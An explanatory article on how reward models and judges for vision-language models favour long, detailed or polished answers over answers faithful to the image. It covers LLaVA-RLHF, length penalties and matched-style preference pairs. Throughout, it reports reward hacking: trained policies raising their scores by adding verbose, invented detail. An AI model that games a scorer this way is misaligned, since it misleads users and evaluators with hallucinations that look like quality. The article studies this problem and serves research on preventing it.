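# Fluency and verbosity overriding visual fidelity in multimodal preference judgments

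## How models learn to judge answers about images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Developers train them partly on comparisons, in which a judge, either a person or another model, looks at two answers to the same question about the same image and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the winner more likely. If the judge prefers long, detailed or well-explained answers to shorter ones that match the image, the model will learn to write that way whether or not its answers are true.

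Most vision-language models have three parts, which *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists as a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder. The encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors. The projector converts those vectors into the form the decoder uses for words, and the decoder, a language model, writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) in *MSRL*, training usually runs in three stages: pretraining on large collections of images with text, supervised tuning on example tasks such as captioning, and finally preference alignment, the stage that uses comparisons.

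### Reward models and the pairwise loss

Preference alignment relies on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question about the same image, with a label for the better one. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give any single answer a numerical score. *BaseReward* (2025), for example, starts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. It adds a small two-layer network that outputs the score, and trains on 2.8 million preference pairs.

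The usual training formula comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(v, q, a) for the score of answer a to question q about image v. The model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a₁ is better than a₂) = σ(r(v, q, a₁) − r(v, q, a₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels as probable as possible. For a winner a⁺ and a loser a⁻, that means minimising the pairwise loss, which *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) writes out for images in this form:

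loss = −log σ(r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻))

The loss depends only on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to one question therefore changes nothing, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning from one question to the next. The loss also doesn't account for why the winner was preferred, so rewarding any feature that is more common among winners than among losers helps to lower it. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for their own training objective. If the score can take any form, the main part of the objective is smallest when the score tracks the logarithm of how much more common an answer is among winners than among losers. If winners and losers differ in author, length and style as well as in accuracy, the score reflects all of those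 differences.

### Judges

A judge is a vision-language model that receives the image, the question, one or two answers and a set of instructions, and writes its verdict as text. Many judges get no special training and rely on the prompt alone. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common formats: a score on a scale, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, sometimes with ties allowed, and a selection from a longer list. One scoring prompt it quotes asks for ratings of "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" on a scale from 1 to 10. Accuracy is one of the four criteria and detail is another, so a judge that gives extra credit for detail is partly following its instructions.

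Developers can also train a judge on preference pairs. The simplest way is to raise the probability that it writes the correct label ("A" or "B"). Newer judges write out their reasoning first and receive a reward when the final verdict matches the label. Labelled comparisons about images are scarce, so Wang and colleagues trained their judge in three stages. They started with a large set of text-only comparisons, with the vision encoder and projector frozen, then used comparisons in which a caption replaced the image, and finally used real images. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test set of preference pairs about images, rose from 66.6% to 75.9%. Much of the skill of judging evidently carries over from text, but a judge trained this way learns most of its standard for a good answer before its training includes any images.

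### Training a model on the scores

The policy is the model in training, the one whose answers the reward model or judge scores. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, receives scores, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Developers rarely let it chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

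objective = average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(score / β). With a small β, a modest difference in score becomes a large difference in behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the starting point of its analysis.

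Several algorithms pursue this goal. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the reward and updates the policy using the difference between the actual and predicted reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and favours those that did better than the rest of the group. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model as well. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, describe it as merging reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one stage. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy so that β × log(policy probability / reference probability) replaces the reward model's score in the pairwise loss. The policy then learns whatever the labels favour directly from the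 preference pairs.

Best-of-N selection is a simpler method that does not change the policy. The policy generates N answers, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. All of these methods are open to reward hacking, where the score from a reward model or judge rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

### Visual fidelity and four properties of the text

Visual fidelity is the degree to which an answer's claims about the image are true. A hallucination is a claim that the image does not support. Early research counted only objects that a caption mentioned and the image lacked. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how later work widened the term to include attributes, relations between objects, and, in some papers, any inaccuracy. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*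 (2025) sorts the errors by scale. Calling apples peaches is an object-level error, getting a clock's material or colour wrong is an attribute-level error, and a mismatch between the text and the image as a whole is a scene-level error.

Four properties of the text tend to travel together with one another, and discussions of "verbosity" often lump them into one.

An answer's length is its number of words or tokens, and its level of detail is the number of specific claims it makes. Longer answers usually contain more claims, but Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separated the two in a text-only experiment with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers repeated three times, which tripled their length without adding information, lost to the originals more often than they won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated material also lost. Answers written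 to cover every relevant aspect beat ordinary answers, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. This judge favored longer answers mainly because they contained more information.

An explanation is a reason given for a claim. It can be short, and it does not have to add an observation. For example, "The sign is red, as stop signs usually are" makes one claim about the picture and supports it with a general fact about stop signs, which would read just as well if the sign in the picture were blue.

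Polish includes formatting, word choice and a confident tone. Some of it is easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text separately from length in characters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote text answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and found that reward models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time. People mostly agreed with the reward models about lists, disagreeing in around 15% of cases. But for jargon and for vague, general statements, the reward models went against the human majority in more than half of cases.

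How confident an answer sounds also affects its score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added only the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers. The share of correct answers that outscored a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across five text-only reward models.

A scorer can measure all four properties without the image, because replacing or deleting the photograph doesn't change the word count, the number of claims, the presence of a reason or the tone. Visual fidelity does depend on the image, since the same sentence can be true of one photograph and false of another. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the caption "two brown horses beside a red fence", in which they change "red" to "blue". The two captions have the same length, author and style, so only the photograph can show which is correct. A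 scorer that ignored the photograph could still guess from the usual colours of fences, and might do better than chance over a large dataset, but it could not establish the colour of this particular fence.

Preference labels are meant to train a reward model to check answers against the image, but the model can often predict the labels from easier cues, such as style or length. Li and colleagues trained a small scoring layer, on top of a frozen vision-language model, to rank human-written captions above a model's captions for the same images. The two sets differed in style and length as well as in accuracy. Although the scorer had full access to the images throughout, it got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, another set of preference pairs, which is worse than chance. When they used it to select among a policy's captions, it favoured the more hallucinated ones in every test.

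### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, to show how a scorer can take account of the image and still get a comparison wrong. Suppose a reward model behaves as if it used this rule:

score = 2 × (share of claims that are correct) + 0.5 × (number of doublings of length beyond 25 words)

A 25-word answer in which every claim is correct scores 2 × 1 + 0 = 2.0. A 200-word answer is three doublings longer (50, 100, 200) and scores 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9 if 70% of its claims are correct. The gap is 0.9, so the reward model picks the longer, less accurate answer with a probability of σ(0.9) ≈ 0.71. The longer answer would score higher as long as more than 25% of its claims were correct.

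When two answers are equally long, this scorer always ranks the more accurate one higher, so a test made up of such pairs would reveal no problem. The problem arises when lengths differ, and training makes it worse. If β = 0.3 and the reference model writes the two answers equally often, the formula for the best policy gives odds of exp(0.9 / 0.3), or about 20 to 1, in favour of the long answer. The policy therefore writes the long answer 95% of the time, even though the scorer's preference for it was only 71%.

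Which answer in the example is better depends on what the reader needs. If the short answer makes three true claims and the long one makes fourteen true claims and six false ones, someone who wants as much correct information as possible and can tolerate errors might reasonably choose the long one. Few people would choose it for a description of a medical scan. The same ambiguity underlies informativeness bias, which is the gap between a judge's accuracy when the better answer is more detailed and its accuracy when the better answer is less detailed.

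### Length bias in text-only reward models

Length bias is a scorer's tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. Researchers first documented it in text-only models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: web question answering, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogue. Answers grew longer in all three, from 100 tokens to 230 on the web questions. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, they compared answers from before and after training within 20-token bands of length. Only 2% of the gain remained on the web questions, 27% on the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On the web questions, language models simulating human raters preferred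 the result to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. These simulated raters may have favoured length too, but they preferred the longest of eight answers from the starting model only 48% of the time, so the length of the final text cannot fully explain the result. The preference labels used to train the reward models favoured longer answers only slightly, since always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 56% to 63% of the time. Reward was much more strongly related to length, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.72.

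Work from 2025 showed that the effect of length was less uniform than earlier results had suggested. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between length and reward and found that reward rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases declined slightly for the longest. A fixed penalty per word therefore corrects too much at some lengths and too little at others. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for the wordier version in 60.1% of their controlled pairs, which was much weaker than the preference for lists. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, proposed a stricter test of individual decisions, in which one answer is rewritten at a different length with the same meaning to see whether the verdict changes.

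The newest reward models can instead be biased against longer answers. Using school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong solution with a correct one of ordinary length (171 words on average), then with a longer version of the correct one rewritten by a language model (477 words on average). A reward model with no length bias would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

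| Reward model | Correct solution wins, ordinary length | Correct solution wins, long version |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Only the older DeBERTa model favours verbose correct answers. The four newer models favour concise ones by 7.5 to 25 points, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for longer answers. The rewriting prompt called for more explanation and context as well as more words, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. The reversal also does not hold on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, where the scores of all four newer models still rise with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, against 0.61 for DeBERTa), though longer answers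 there may be better. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to GRPO training, the answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly.

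## LLaVA-RLHF: longer answers, more invented detail and a length penalty

In September 2023, Sun, Shen and colleagues published *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, which applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. RLHF trains a model against a reward model built from people's comparisons of answers. To their knowledge, they were the first to use it successfully on a vision-language model, and they named the result LLaVA-RLHF. They noticed that RLHF often made answers longer, and that longer answers about images tended to contain more hallucinations. One of their remedies was to reduce the reward for every token.

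### The human comparisons

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's original 150,000 training conversations from captions and object positions, without access to the photographs, and some of them did not match the pictures. Sun and colleagues kept 98,000 of these conversations, added 122,000 human-annotated examples (yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions), and trained a new supervised model on the mixture. They then sampled new answers from this model for 10,000 held-out conversations and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 in total to compare the answers in pairs.

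The instructions put honesty before helpfulness, so workers first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only if the two answers tied. Under this rule, a plain, accurate answer should beat a detailed one with a mistake. One of the three worked examples, at least as printed in the paper, contradicts the rule. According to its explanation, the first description of a sleeping cat gets the paws wrong and the second is accurate, yet the first is labeled as having fewer hallucinations.

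The strict order of priorities is also lost in training, because the reward model learns only which answer won and gives a single score for both honesty and helpfulness. If it misses an error, it can raise the score for the detail that contains the error. Sun and colleagues mention a separate reward model for honesty as a possible next step.

### Why the reward model missed hallucinations

Sun and colleagues built the reward model from the supervised model, which gave it a basic ability to handle images but also passed on the supervised model's weaknesses in connecting words to pictures. If the policy mistakes a yellow cap for a red one, a reward model with the same origins may well make the same mistake and miss the error. In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers, which Sun and colleagues attributed to these inherited weaknesses.

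Judging each answer as a whole makes the problem harder. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF-V* that one verdict on a long answer does little to show which parts were good or bad. They instead had annotators correct the false passages and leave the rest of each answer unchanged.

The usual defence against reward hacking is to keep collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Sun and colleagues thought this was too expensive and doubted it would make the reward model much better at spotting errors, so they made three other changes.

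### Three remedies

Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra text to compare with the answer, a method they call factual augmentation. Many of the training photographs came from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes, and for these the reward model received five human captions along with the image, question and answer. For questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, it received three written rationales for the correct answer. It had this text both when it learned from the comparisons and when it scored the policy. If all five captions describe a dog on a beach and the answer mentions a cat, the reward model can find the mistake by comparing the texts, even if it misreads the photograph. The method works less well for small details, because captions summarise a scene and can't be used to check a claim about something they leave out.

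The reinforcement learning data included 12,000 multiple-choice and 10,000 yes/no questions with known answers. Sun and colleagues describe a penalty for contradicting those answers, but the settings they list instead give a bonus of 2 points for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The bonus does not apply to the other 50,000 training prompts, which are open-ended and leave far more room for added detail.

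**A length penalty.** Sun and colleagues acknowledge that users and automatic evaluators may prefer verbose answers. They penalise length anyway, because for vision-language models the additional text tends to bring additional hallucinations. The formula is in the paper's appendix:

length term = coefficient × (tokens in the answer / 896)

The maximum answer length is 896 tokens. The length coefficient is −10 for general questions and −40 for requests to describe an image in detail. It is +2.5 for complex reasoning questions, which rewards longer answers. The appendix lists these values without explaining them. An incomplete answer also loses 8 points.

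If the length term is simply added to the reward model's score, 100 extra tokens lower the total by about 1.1 points on a general question. By the pairwise formula, the longer answer then breaks even only if its score without the length term is high enough to win about 75% of comparisons. In a detailed description, the same 100 tokens lower the total by about 4.5 points, which raises the break-even win rate to 99%. On a reasoning question, they add almost 0.3 points.

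### Better scores, but no fewer hallucinations

Sun and colleagues used two main tests. In LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers against those of a text-only version of GPT-4, and the result is a percentage of the reference score, which can exceed 100. They created the second test, MMHal-Bench, to measure hallucination, and designed its 96 questions so that the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA would get them wrong. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. Its public interface did not accept images at the time, so it relied on a list of objects in the picture and a human-written reference answer.

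| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7B | 81.0 | 1.55 | 76% |
| Supervised model, 7B | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% |
| Original LLaVA, 13B | 84.9 | 1.11 | 84% |
| Supervised model, 13B | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% |

Both scores rose after RLHF, but the share of answers with hallucinations also rose by one or two percentage points, or only one or two questions out of 96. The supervised models already had all of the improvement over the original LLaVA on this measure.

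The rating scale explains how the MMHal-Bench score could rise anyway. Answers with a hallucination get 0, 1 or 2 depending on how informative they are, and answers without one get 3 to 6, with the top mark for good analysis or reasoning. Since the share of answers with a hallucination hardly changed, the higher average must come from higher ratings within each group. The judge's instructions also include the line "detailed analysis or reasoning should be encouraged". Sun and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and recommend using both tests together.

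Their comparison of training methods, all on the 7B model, gives the clearest sign of reward hacking:

| Training after the supervised stage | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model raised the general score by 5.6 points but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy earning reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison includes no answer lengths to support it.

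No experiment tests the length penalty alone. The bottom row adds factual augmentation and the points for known answers together, and it is unclear from the paper whether the ordinary RLHF runs already included the length penalty. The gain from 1.8 to 2.1 therefore cannot be attributed to any one remedy. The largest gains on LLaVA-Bench, from 95.0 to 109.5 for the 7B model and from 93.9 to 110.1 for the 13B model, were in complex reasoning, the one category where the coefficient rewarded length. This is consistent with GPT-4 favouring longer answers as a judge, but reasoning questions may also benefit more from RLHF for other reasons.

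A smaller experiment raises doubts about even the augmented reward model. Sun and colleagues used it to filter the original LLaVA training data, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples, and trained new models on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores rose from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, while the hallucination results stayed largely the same. Sun and colleagues suggest that limits in the reward model may partly explain the small effect.

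Yu and colleagues evaluated LLaVA-RLHF on MMHal-Bench with human annotators instead of GPT-4, because they concluded that the benchmark's written annotations were too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably. Sun and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination, but they had measured this on two models without RLHF. The annotators found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers and 70.8% of the original LLaVA's. When Yu and colleagues added 50 prompts for detailed descriptions, the figures were 72.6% and 80.8%. The improvement was much larger on a test that counts only mentions of common objects that aren't in the picture, where the share of descriptions with such an error fell from 63.0% to 38.1%. These comparisons leave out the intermediate supervised model, so they combine the effect of RLHF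 with that of the better supervised data.

### The airport example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the benefits of RLHF with the question "Where is this photo taken?" The reference answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from a slogan in the picture, "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The supervised model's eight-word answer identifies the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF's 59-word answer places the scene in the baggage claim area, "specifically in the lobby of the George Bush Intercontinental Airport", adds that a large sign gives the airport's name, and lists the people, handbags and suitcases as further evidence of an airport. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer.

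The slogan suggests that the city is Houston, but it doesn't identify the airport. Houston has two large commercial airports, George Bush Intercontinental and William P. Hobby. The model's answer may be correct, since George Bush Intercontinental is the bigger of the two, but the reference answer gives no basis for the name or for the claim that a sign displays it. The baggage claim area is also a guess, though a more reasonable one. The instructions for the MMHal-Bench judge include the same question as a worked example, and the example's list of objects includes "Luggage and bags", but people carry luggage in every part of an airport.

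That worked example also includes an answer that places the scene at a terminal entrance and says the exact location "cannot be determined from the image". The instructions classify this answer as free of hallucination. By the same standard, LLaVA-RLHF's answer is more specific than the evidence allows. Its extra length includes real observations (the suitcases), unsupported detail (the name) and an explanation that makes it sound as if the model had read the name off a sign.

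A second example in the paper shows a longer answer that is more accurate. The question is about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but nobody is riding it. The original LLaVA answers that the rider is a woman, and the supervised model answers that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF's answer of about 80 words correctly describes a parked motorcycle and declines to guess, although it goes on to discuss what the rider's gender might be.

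### What a charge per token cannot do

A length penalty treats these two long answers alike. On a general question, it subtracts 10 / 896, or about 0.011 points, for each additional token, so "George Bush Intercontinental" and "handbags, and suitcases" each lower the score by roughly 0.05 points. Which phrase the policy keeps therefore depends on the reward model's score, and the penalty can help with accuracy only if the reward model already gives the true detail a higher score. If the reward model scores specific names highly whether or not they are correct, the policy may drop "handbags, and suitcases" first.

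A length penalty can still reduce the number of answers with hallucinations because shorter answers make fewer claims. Suppose that every claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with three claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has a 64% chance. Cutting the long answer down to three claims would lower the hallucination rate without making the remaining claims any more reliable, and would remove about sixteen true statements along with one false one.

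The link between length and error also varies with the type of question. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of vision-language models on chest X-rays, a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination was longer than a randomly chosen clean one 78% of the time. For short, targeted questions the figure was 45%, so length did not help identify errors. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) questions whether length itself causes hallucinations. Changing the image or the accompanying text made them appear earlier in the answer, which suggests that the model's reliance on context, including what it has already written, may matter more than length.

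Other training methods have reduced hallucination without shorter answers. *FGAIF* (2024) used detailed feedback from AI models, and its 7B model outperformed LLaVA-RLHF on every metric in the main comparison despite giving longer answers.

### Length terms in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use length terms for answers about images, though usually in forms that depend on a reference answer or on correctness. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains vision-language models to make better use of visual memory, allows an answer up to twice the length of the reference answer before any penalty applies. If L is the number of words in the answer and G the number in the reference, the penalty is:

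−0.5 × min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G)

If the reference answer is ten words long, a 20-word answer loses no points, a 30-word answer loses 0.25, and an answer of 40 or more words loses 0.5. A separate correctness score runs from 0 to 1, so the length penalty is at most half of what a fully correct answer earns. When an answer is short enough to avoid the length penalty, an invented detail lowers its score only if the model that scores correctness detects it.

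Some recent projects have had to stop answers from becoming too short. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), rewarding accuracy made answers steadily shorter and often incomplete, so the training adds a penalty that encourages more detail, applied only to wrong answers. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, argue that image captions need both upper and lower length limits, because a captioner can cover more of the picture by writing too much or avoid errors by writing too little. They withhold the reward for good writing when a caption differs too much in length from a reference caption. They reward accuracy separately, by splitting the caption into claims and measuring the share that a vision-language model confirms against the image. Adding a false claim lowers that share if the model catches it, but added length alone does not.

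## Preference pairs that hold style constant

A length penalty adjusts the score after a reward model has learned to favour long answers. Developers can also change the preference pairs so that both answers have much the same length, wording and tone but disagree about the image. A property that both answers share can't distinguish the winner from the loser, so the pair gives no signal to reward it. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 applied this idea to hallucination, all training the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

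### Two dogs or three

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a sofa and a ball on the rug. Here are two invented preference pairs for it:

| Pair | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The photo shows two dogs on a sofa. | The photo shows three dogs on a sofa. |
| Unmatched | The photo shows two dogs on a sofa, with a red ball lying on the rug. | The photo shows three dogs on a sofa. |

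DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words (treating each word as one token). In the matched pair, "The photo shows" adds the same amount to both answers, so it cancels out. "Dogs on a sofa" nearly cancels too, since only the number before it differs. Training therefore lowers the loss almost entirely by making "two" more likely relative to "three" for this photograph.

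Training can lower the loss more easily on the unmatched pair, by making the extra words more likely. Suppose β is 0.5 and the log probability of each of the eight extra words rises by 0.5. The better answer's log probability rises by 8 × 0.5 = 4, and the pairwise formula now gives it a probability of σ(0.5 × 4), or 88%. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, yet the policy is as likely as before to write "three dogs". To reach the same loss on the matched pair, the odds of "two" against "three" would have to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

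The ball is in the image, so the extra words do no harm in this pair. But if the preferred answers in thousands of such pairs all had an extra clause, the policy could learn to add one when describing any picture.

Even matched pairs don't guarantee that the policy uses the image. If most errors in the data are overcounts, the policy can learn to prefer small numbers. Adding a second photograph, showing three dogs, for which "three" is the better answer, removes that shortcut. If training raises the log odds of "two" over "three" by the same amount d for both photographs, the combined loss is −log σ(βd) − log σ(−βd), which is lowest when d = 0. Only a change that depends on the picture can improve both pairs. Developers also train judges on answers with one altered fact, but the three methods here train policies.

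### RLHF-V: correcting only the wrong segments

Yu and colleagues split the difference between a better and a worse answer into three parts:

difference = true preference + shallow bias + random variation in wording

A shallow bias might be a word that happens to occur more often in the better answers. A policy that learns this bias is moving toward reward hacking. Random variation doesn't push the policy in any direction, but it hides the true preference, so more data is needed. Both the bias and the variation should shrink if the better answer is a copy of the worse one with only the mistakes corrected.

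Annotators made corrected copies of answers to 1,400 prompts by Muffin, an open vision-language model. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers.

The training objective, dense DPO, gives the corrected words more weight. It replaces an answer's log probability with a weighted average:

(1 / N) × (sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens)

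N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ is 5. In a 60-token answer with 5 corrected tokens, the corrected tokens get 25 / 80, or 31%, of the weight instead of 8%. Dividing by N is meant to stop longer answers from getting higher scores.

Training cut the share of Muffin's detailed descriptions that mentioned a common object missing from the picture from 50.5% to 12.2%. On a broader set of 146 prompts, human annotators found hallucinations in 74.7% of answers before training and 55.5% after. Only about half of this second drop came from the preference pairs, because fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of short questions with human answers, had already lowered the rate to 65.1%. Dense DPO's weighting made little difference, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, which is three more answers with hallucinations.

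Yu and colleagues also trained Muffin on 2,200 hallucination comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF, in which workers had ranked whole answers. About 200 corrected pairs reduced hallucination as much as roughly ten times that number of ranked pairs. This supports correction, but it isn't a clean test of matched style because the corrected answers came from Muffin itself and the ranked answers came from a different model.

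In another experiment, they did the opposite and taught the policy a more detailed style by fine-tuning it on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The policy then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and 75.3% of its answers contained hallucinations, almost 20 percentage points more than without those descriptions.

Correcting an answer can still reduce how much it contains, since the simplest way to fix an invented object is to delete it. The evidence is mixed on whether the trained model described less. GPT-4's rating of the model's detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench fell from 79.7 to 75.3, but the model's informativeness score on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0.

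### HA-DPO: rewriting both answers

Human correction is expensive. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 instead, in a method called hallucination-aware DPO (HA-DPO). The model being trained first describes a picture from Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs. GPT-4 then compares the description with the annotations and replaces any sentence it classifies as false.

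At this point the better answer is partly in GPT-4's style and the worse one is in the policy's, so DPO could learn to imitate GPT-4. To prevent this, GPT-4 rewrites both answers three times, with instructions not to change any facts. The 2,000 images yielded 6,000 accurate and 6,000 hallucinated descriptions. About 10,000 question-and-answer pairs brought the training data to 16,000 pairs. The objective is ordinary DPO, with an optional second term that keeps the policy close to its earlier supervised training. Of the three models in the study, only MiniGPT-4 used that term.

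Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 with and without the rewriting step that matches style, and measured repetition by the share of distinct four-word sequences in each description. At β = 0.1, the share was 25.9% without matched style and 90.0% with it. At β = 1, which holds the policy much closer to the reference model, the share was 91.8% without matched style and 95.4% with it. The original model scored 98.0%. In the worst cases without matched style, the policy repeated the same word or sentence over and over. Matching style made training more stable, but repetition is a different problem from hallucination, so this comparison doesn't show how much the rewriting helped with accuracy.

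The overall reduction in hallucination was small. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, from 51.2% to 49.1% for InstructBLIP and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5. MiniGPT-4 improved much more on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Its accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. But the original MiniGPT-4 had answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, so it could gain a lot just by learning to answer "no". LLaVA-1.5, which did not have this bias, improved from 89.6% to 90.5%.

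### RLAIF-V: sampling both answers from the same model

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs without rewriting answers. The policy answers each prompt several times with the same settings but different random seeds, so the better and worse answers should have similar styles.

To find out which answer is better, a language model then splits each answer into separate claims and turns each claim into a question. "The clock reads around 11:20", for example, becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" Given the image, an open vision-language model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". Each answer starts at zero and loses a point for every claim for which "no" is more likely. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, and Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt. They then drop pairs in which the better answer is too short, until the average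 difference in length is less than one word.

Training consists of four rounds of ordinary DPO, each using 4,000 prompts and new answers from the latest version of the policy. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the share of detailed descriptions with an invented common object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. Human annotators, using the 146 prompts from the RLHF-V study, found hallucinations in 67.1% of answers before training and 44.5% after. For a 12-billion-parameter model that checked its own claims, the rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

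One experiment comes close to isolating the style control. Yu and colleagues took the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset and trained LLaVA-1.5 on three versions of the pairs:

| Better answer | Worse answer | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the policy | Sampled from the policy | 10.1% |
| Human correction from RLHF-V | Sampled from the policy | 25.7% |
| Human correction from RLHF-V | Uncorrected original from RLHF-V | 28.5% |

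People had checked the better answers in the middle row, yet the results were much worse than in the top row. Yu and colleagues suspect that the human corrections introduced superficial patterns for the policy to learn. The bottom row complicates this explanation because its pairs gave the worst results despite matching closely in style, with each better answer a corrected copy of the worse one. However, none of the original answers came from LLaVA-1.5, and the models that wrote them tend to make different mistakes.

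Where the answers come from may therefore matter as much as whether their styles match. A policy learns to reduce hallucination most easily from errors it makes itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) identifies this as a crucial factor. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model makes it hard to learn from answers that the reference model would rarely write. Sampling both answers from the policy both solves this problem and matches their style, so the experiment can't separate the two benefits.

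Matching style also helps little if the labels are poor. People agreed with the preference pairs 96.7% of the time when the checking model checked each answer's claims separately, but only 66.7% of the time when it gave each answer a single overall grade. Training on the overall-grade pairs reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects only from 54.5% to 53.1%, while training on the same amount of data with separately checked claims reduced it to 20.6%.

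### Traces that matching leaves behind

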